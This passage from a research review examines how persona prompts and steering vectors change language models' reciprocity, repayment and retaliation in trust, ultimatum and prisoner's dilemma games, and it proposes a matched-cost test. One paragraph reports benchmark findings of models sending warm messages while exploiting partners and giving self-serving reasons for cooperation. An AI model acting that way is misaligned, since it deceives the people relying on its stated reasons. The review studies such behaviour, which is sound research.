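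The researchers also scored the emotional tone of sentences about the past in the agents' written reasoning. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average fell from 0.60 without memory to −0.24 with a memory of three past interactions. With that memory, the average was already slightly negative in the first 30 of the 500 steps, and the researchers infer that Gemini interprets longer histories more negatively. But half the agents, chosen at random, began as defectors, so even the early histories contained real defections. Giving a model records that differ only in length, with the same proportion of defections, would test this explanation better.

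Agreeableness still correlated with cooperation at 0.55 when agents could see one past interaction. Hishiki and colleagues calculated the correlation only for that memory length, so we can't tell whether agreeable agents remained more cooperative than the others as cooperation collapsed.

### What a model predicts and what it does

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* compared what three models (Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) predicted about personas with how the models acted in those roles. The models played the sender in a trust game as 50 characters with demographic details and random Big Five scores. Separately, the researchers asked each model how attributes such as age, education and openness affect trust.

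For each attribute, Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the predicted order matches the order of the average transfers. It is 1 when the orders match exactly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the median correlation across nine attributes.

| What the model had to predict | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, without the game's rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
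| Trust, with the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent, with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Giving the models the rules didn't make their predictions more consistent with their behaviour. The paper concludes that asking for dollar amounts produces more accurate rankings, but for the smaller Llama it produced the least accurate ones. The predictions also depended on the question. For age, the larger Llama's correlation was −1 when it predicted trust without the rules and 1 when it predicted dollar amounts, so it had almost no consistent belief about age for its behaviour to match.

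A second measure compared the predicted and actual shares of the variation in transfers that each attribute explained. When asked about dollars, all three models overestimated openness's share by about 55 percentage points. A model may therefore correctly identify which characters should trust more and still be badly wrong about how much the trait affects its own play.

The rank correlations are rough. An attribute with three levels has only six possible orders, so a random order has a 50% chance of giving a correlation of at least 0.5. With only 50 characters, some levels must also have had few members, which makes the observed order noisy. The nine attributes didn't include agreeableness, the trait with the clearest effect in other experiments.

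Putting a model's own predictions into the role-playing prompt raised the correlation between those predictions and its behaviour from 0.50 to 0.80 in the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 in the smaller one. In Gemma, the correlation fell from 0.40 to almost zero. When the researchers inserted slightly altered predictions instead, behaviour followed them poorly in all three models, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.30. A prompt that describes how a type of person behaves may not make a model behave that way.

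The models also predicted their own transfers over several rounds against receivers who returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5. Their errors generally grew as they predicted further ahead. All these tests concern the sender, so they don't show whether a model can predict how a character will repay trust.

Yan and colleagues studied repayment and found that a model's expectations about receivers predicted its own returns better than human expectations did, though the example exchange in the prompt probably explains much of the match.

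A model's messages, reasoning and moves also don't always match. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for social behaviour in games, distinguishes "masked cooperation", in which a model cooperates while giving self-serving reasons, from "performative prosociality", in which it sends warm messages while exploiting its partner. An agreeable persona could easily produce performative prosociality if it changed the model's tone more than its choices, so friendly messages shouldn't count as positive reciprocity.

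### Which findings survive

The table sets the main persona results side by side. "Yes" means that the direction held, even if the size varied.

| Persona or goal | Game | Shift | Survived a change of wording or model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive (Phelps and Russell) | Prisoner's dilemma | Weaker response to the partner's conduct | Yes, in three versions of GPT-3.5 |
| Altruistic (Phelps and Russell) | Prisoner's dilemma | Stronger or weaker response than the control group | No, it varied by version |
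| More agreeable (Sakai and colleagues) | Prisoner's dilemma | More lenient towards a constant defector | No, not in GPT-5 |
| Feeling type (Qiu) | Prisoner's dilemma | More cooperation than Thinking types | Yes, in three models and with a shorter prompt |
| Payoff-maximising (Ye and colleagues) | Prisoner's dilemma | High or low cooperation | No, it varied by format |
| Selfish (*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*) | Trust game, one-shot | Less repayment | Yes, in three chatbots |
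| Less altruistic (Jackson and colleagues) | Trust game | Less repayment | Yes, in five models |
| Dark (Ferraz and colleagues) | Ultimatum game | More or fewer rejections | No, it varied by model and wording |
| More agreeable (Zakazov and colleagues) | Ultimatum game | Fewer rejections | Mostly, across seven models |
| Self-interested (Lu and colleagues) | Ultimatum game | Fewer rejections of the lowest offer | Tested only on GPT-4o |

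The findings on repayment are the most consistent across models, but the studies behind them changed the model without systematically varying the wording. Ye and colleagues' results make this a serious gap. The effect of wording might be smaller in a one-shot game, where a different opening move can't influence later rounds, but their games show that it can be large even against scripted partners, whose strategy is fixed.

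Retaliation is much less stable. In Ferraz and colleagues' results, the effect of dark personas on retaliation reverses, which rules out any general claim that these personas make models more or less vengeful. Conclusions about retaliation therefore have to specify the model and the exact prompt.

Changing memory length or persona format affects cooperation rates enough to overturn conclusions about them. These changes could also overturn conclusions about reciprocity if they alter the model's treatment of cooperators and defectors by different amounts, but neither experiment reports whether they do. Until researchers measure this, they shouldn't compare reciprocity between experiments that show models different amounts of history.

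A simple check would be to write several versions of both the persona and the neutral prompt, then calculate the retaliation response for each. Suppose three neutral prompts give 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. If three versions of a selfish persona give 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the persona lowers retaliation whichever versions one compares. If they give 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45, their average matches the neutral average of 0.25, but the result depends on which version the researcher chose. Phelps and Russell already wrote three prompts for each disposition, so breaking down their results by prompt would be a good place to start.

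## Do the willingness to reward and the willingness to retaliate move independently?

Selfish or less altruistic personas lowered repayment in three early chatbots and five newer models, while dark personas made some models retaliate more and others less. The willingness to reward and the willingness to retaliate may therefore be separate dispositions that a prompt can change independently. But the same pattern could come from a single disposition that the games measure unequally.

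### In people, the two are almost unrelated

*Success and Prevalence of Homo Reciprocans* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2006) found almost no relationship between the willingness to repay kindness and the willingness to punish unkindness in a survey of about 21,000 Germans. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how well six statements described them. Three were about returning favours and helping people who had been kind, and three were about taking revenge and answering insults with insults. The correlation between respondents' average scores on the two sets was 0.024, so either score explains less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in the other.

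Women and older people also scored higher on positive reciprocity and lower on negative reciprocity. The number of close friends people had rose with positive reciprocity and fell with negative reciprocity. The published version, *Homo Reciprocans* (2009), links positive reciprocity to higher wages and harder work.

Falk and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, analysed the Global Preferences Survey, which covers about 80,000 people in 76 countries. The correlation between positive and negative reciprocity was 0.010 among individuals, after allowing for differences between countries, and −0.154 among country averages, which was not statistically significant. Positive reciprocity was much more closely correlated with altruism, at 0.33 among individuals and 0.71 among country averages.

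The worldwide correlation between the two kinds of reciprocity is close to zero, but the correlation was significant at the 1 per cent level in 19 of the 76 countries, whereas chance alone would produce about one. It is probably positive in some of these 19 countries and negative in others.

Random errors in the answers can't explain why the correlation is so weak. Such errors shrink a correlation according to

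observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Falk and colleagues cite correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 when people answer the same item twice. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.020 instead of 0.010.

A more serious problem is that the answers may not reflect behaviour. The survey measures negative reciprocity only by asking people how willing they are to punish or take revenge. For positive reciprocity, it also asks what thank-you present they would give a stranger who helped them when they were lost. *The Preference Survey Module* (2023) compared Tehran students' answers to such questions with their choices in real games. Answers about hypothetical versions of the games predicted the students' behaviour, but their general descriptions of their own reciprocity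 did not.

Experimental results match the survey results, though. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, challenged the theory that both dispositions express one preference for fairness. They found that people's tendency to reject unfair ultimatum offers was unrelated to several indicators of positive reciprocity, according to a summary by Egloff, Richter and Schmukle (2013) in *Need for conclusive evidence that positive and negative reciprocity are unrelated*. In one-shot public goods games, people who contribute if others do also punish others about as much as habitual free-riders do.

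These correlations compare different people, whereas a persona changes how one model behaves, so a closer human parallel is a change of situation. When people have to maintain a public good instead of creating one, with identical incentives, they show less positive reciprocity and punish more, so one change of framing can evidently move the two in opposite directions.

*An Experimental Study of Asymmetric Reciprocity* cites a 2002 finding by Offerman that people harm others in response to bad intentions more readily than they reward good ones. This difference in average strength doesn't show that the two tendencies move independently. Even if everyone retaliates more strongly than they reward, people who retaliate more could also reward more.

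### Steering one small model

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang built separate steering vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B. For altruism, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas and collected answers to each under five altruistic and five self-interested prompts. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for altruism from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested one less than 50. The vector *x* is the average difference between Qwen's internal activations on the two kinds of answer, taken at layer 20 of 28. While the model played, they changed its activation *a* at that layer to

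*a* + β*x*

A positive β steers towards altruism and a negative β steers away from it.

With no steering, the model gave away an average of $15 out of $100 in the dictator game. With the steering strength β at 3, it gave as much as $55. Negative values of β made its choices only slightly more selfish down to −2, and below that it offered more money again. Similarly, altruistic prompts raised the altruism ratings, but self-interested prompts produced about the same ratings as no prompt.

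Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions in its activations. The $15 starting point favours the first, simpler explanation, because giving could fall by at most $15 but rise by as much as $85. That starting point doesn't explain why strong negative steering increased the offers, but answers also became less coherent at extreme settings.

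The rise from $15 to $55 is an increase in unconditional generosity, since the recipient had done nothing. None of the games gave the model a chance to repay someone who had been kind to it. The altruism vector may even point partly away from positive reciprocity, because one of the self-interested prompts asked for an emphasis on reciprocity and fair exchange, while one of the altruistic prompts asked for giving without expecting reciprocity.

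The researchers tested forgiveness in eight scenarios. In one, the model and another player each received $25 from a shared pool, and the other player took an extra $15. The model could pay $5 to make that player lose $15. In others, the model decided how much to send to a partner who had previously kept everything, or chose between a partner who usually returned a fair share and one who rarely did.

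Steering GPT-4.1-mini towards forgiveness raised its forgiveness ratings in every game, but its choices became less forgiving in the trust, punishment and partner-choice games. Its trust-game answers show how this could happen. Under strong steering, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence cautiously and sent around $30 to a partner who had previously cheated, as a measured sign of trust. Without steering, it tended to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and focus on what it might gain by investing.

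Some of these choices are poor measures of retaliation. The unreliable partner had cheated other players but not the model, so avoiding that partner is prudence rather than retaliation. In the punishment scenario, paying the $5 leaves the model with $20 and the other player with $25, instead of $25 and $40, so a dislike of inequality could also explain the choice to pay. The model never had the same option to punish a player who had behaved fairly, so the results don't show whether steering changed retaliation specifically or punishment in general.

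GPT-4.1-mini selected the answers used to build the vectors, rated the results and extracted the model's decisions. Extracting a dollar amount is simple, so the figures of $15 and $55 are fairly reliable. The ratings are less reliable, because GPT-4.1-mini may give higher ratings to the kind of language it selected for the vectors. In a game about compensating someone for an earlier loss, the altruism rating tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, while the amount offered rose by only half.

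Results from one small model can show that forgiving language doesn't guarantee forgiving choices, but not that altruism and forgiveness are separate in language models generally. A more direct test would apply the forgiveness vector when the model has a kindness to repay and the altruism vector when it can punish, then check whether either vector changes the model's choices.

### When a model can pay for either

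*Corrupted by Reasoning* tested models without personas in a group game where they could both reward and punish. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose a group with or without sanctions and decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the group with sanctions then received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend to reward or punish the others. Each token spent on reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

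The table shows the number of punishments for each reward. Free riders are players who contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Player | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.66 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 0.08 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 0.22 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 0.60 | 69% |
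| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.88 | 30% |

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. The paper calls this a strong preference for rewards, which describes GPT-4o well but o3-mini at high reasoning less well. Punishment was also three times as powerful as reward. If the ratio of punishment to reward counts tokens, the four of nine models with a ratio above one-third destroyed more of the other players' money than they gave them.

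The ratio also depends on who is available to punish. GPT-4o's groups contained no free riders, so even a model as ready to retaliate as people are might have had little reason to punish. o1-mini probably couldn't punish many of its free riders, because it chose the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time. The ratio can't show whether the two dispositions move together, because a ratio of 0.5 could come from one punishment and two rewards or from 50 and 100. Separate figures for tokens spent on each high contributor and on each free rider would be more informative.

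### Both dispositions under the same personas

In Cross and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4o personas that punished a selfish player later returned more in a trust game than those that chose not to. The difference was about one standard deviation of the returns within each group, compared with about a third of a standard deviation among people, so punishing and repaying appear more closely linked in the personas than in people.

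The prompt may have created some of that link, because a model could use the persona's stated "cooperation tendency" to decide both whether to punish and how much to return. The players were also punishing on someone else's behalf, and the amount returned partly reflects ordinary generosity.

*Social Priors* exposed the same models to generous and exploitative partners, although the models' dispositions came from training instead of prompts. With ten exchanges on record, the prosocial models sent about $1.30 more than the antisocial ones to generous partners and $4.20 more to exploitative ones. What this implies for reward and retaliation depends on how much each group would send to a partner with no record. If the prosocial models would send Δ dollars more in that case, then

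- the antisocial models' reward response is larger by Δ − 1.30
- their retaliation response is larger by 4.20 − Δ

With Δ at $2, antisocial training strengthened both responses. With Δ at $1, it weakened reward and strengthened retaliation, and with Δ at $5, it strengthened reward and weakened retaliation. Δ is probably positive, because the prosocial models expected partners without a record to return more money, but their expectations don't determine its size. Withholding money may also have been self-protection.

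Willingness to reward and willingness to retaliate moved in opposite directions most clearly in Lu and colleagues' copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned for self-interest. It returned money less often than the original GPT-4o but rejected unequal offers more often. This too was an effect of training, and the rejections may only mean that what the model learned in one game did not carry over to another.

Among persona prompts, the sharpest contrast comes from Ferraz and colleagues, whose personas explained much more of the variation in proposers' offers than in responders' rejections. But the proposer moves first, so a generous offer can't be a reward for kindness. The contrast is evidence that personas change bargaining or generosity more consistently than punishment, but it doesn't show how they affect positive reciprocity.

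The drop in repayment under selfish personas is similarly weak evidence, because a receiver who becomes less generous to everyone also returns less. Phelps and Russell's competitive persona responded less to its partner's behavior, which is some evidence that reward and retaliation can weaken together, though the published totals can't confirm it. The persona experiments therefore haven't shown whether the two dispositions are independent or linked.

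### Other explanations for the asymmetry

One disposition can look more stable than the other because its rate is already close to 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose a persona halves the odds that a model takes an action. If the model took the action 50 per cent of the time before, the rate falls to 33 per cent. If it took the action 98 per cent of the time, the rate falls only to 96 per cent. The first drop is more than eight times as large in percentage points, although the effect on the odds is the same. GPT-5.1 accepted every unfair offer under all of Ferraz and colleagues' personas, so their experiment could not have shown a persona making it more forgiving.

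Punishing is also cheaper than rewarding in most of these games. Returning $1 in a trust game costs the receiver $1, but a responder who rejects €8 out of €40 loses €8 and costs the proposer €32, four times as much. In Sun and Zhang's punishment scenario, each dollar spent on punishment destroys three.

This difference in price could make one disposition look like two. Suppose that a model values each dollar it gives to a kind partner, or takes from an unkind one, at *v* dollars of its own money. It will then

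- return money in the trust game if *v* > 1
- pay $5 to remove $15 if *v* > 0.33
- reject €8 out of €40 if *v* > 0.25

A selfish persona that lowers *v* from 1.2 to 0.6 stops the model from repaying kindness but doesn't change its punishment, even though both depend on this single number.

The games also differ in the choices they allow. A receiver can return any amount, so even a small change in disposition shows up in the average. A responder can only accept or reject, so a change is visible only if it switches the model's decision.

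A persona may also change what a model expects of its partner. Sun and Zhang built vectors for expecting other players to be altruistic or forgiving. These changed the model's predictions about others more than the vectors for its own behaviour did, so the two kinds of vector are at least partly distinct. A suspicious persona might therefore defect more without being any more willing to give up some of its own payoff to retaliate.

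### A test with matched costs

A fair test would measure the willingness to reward and the willingness to retaliate in the same game, at the same price to the player, and include a neutral condition. *Rethinking Reciprocity*, by Malmendier and colleagues, uses an ordinary dictator game as the neutral condition and compares giving in it with giving after kind or unkind treatment in a double-dictator game.

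For a language model, one version could work as follows. The model and a partner each start with 20 tokens. The partner either gives the model 5 tokens or takes 5 from it. The model can then spend up to 5 tokens, and each one adds 3 to the partner's total or removes 3 from it, as the model chooses. There are no further rounds. In half the runs, a computer makes the transfer instead of the partner, and the prompt makes this clear. The two measures are

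- reward response = tokens spent on helping after the partner gives − tokens spent on helping after the computer gives
- retaliation response = tokens spent on harming after the partner takes − tokens spent on harming after the computer takes

The computer's transfers leave both players with the same amounts as the partner's do, so a dislike of inequality can't explain why a model responds differently to the two. A persona that helps everyone would have a reward response of zero, and one that harms everyone would have a retaliation response of zero. Each measure has its own neutral condition, so the two measures share no sampling error.

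The researcher then runs the game with no persona and with each of several personas. The figures below are invented and assume that the model without a persona spends 2 tokens on each response, so both can rise or fall. The last two columns show two possible outcomes for retaliation.

| Persona | Change in reward | Change in retaliation, if unrelated | Change in retaliation, if linked |
|---|---|---|---|
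| Selfish | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Competitive | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Proud | 0.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Agreeable | +0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Fair-minded | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Patient | +1.0 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Correlation with change in reward | | −0.12 | 0.95 |

If reward and retaliation are unrelated, knowing how a persona changes one barely helps predict how it changes the other. The fair-minded and patient personas both reward more, but one retaliates more and the other less. If the two are linked, personas strengthen or weaken both together.

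If every sign in the last column were reversed, the correlation would be −0.95 and the two dispositions would still be linked. Personas would vary along a single scale from hostile to kind, with kinder ones rewarding more and retaliating less. Only a correlation near zero would suggest independence, provided the personas changed both rewarding and retaliation by more than chance would.

Six personas are far too few to test whether the two move independently, because the 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation of −0.12 would run from about −0.85 to 0.77. With 100 personas, it would run from about −0.31 to 0.08. Measurement noise also weakens the observed correlation. If the measures of reward and retaliation each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.95 would appear as about 0.48, so researchers should run every persona at least twice and correct for the disagreement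 between runs.

The choice of personas can also determine the answer. A set of kind, forgiving characters and cruel, vengeful ones would produce a negative correlation because of how it was chosen. The descriptions should therefore cover many traits without mentioning gratitude or revenge, and each should be worded in several ways. Researchers should calculate the correlation separately for each model, since a positive correlation in one and a negative correlation in another would average out, making the two tendencies look independent when they are linked in both models.
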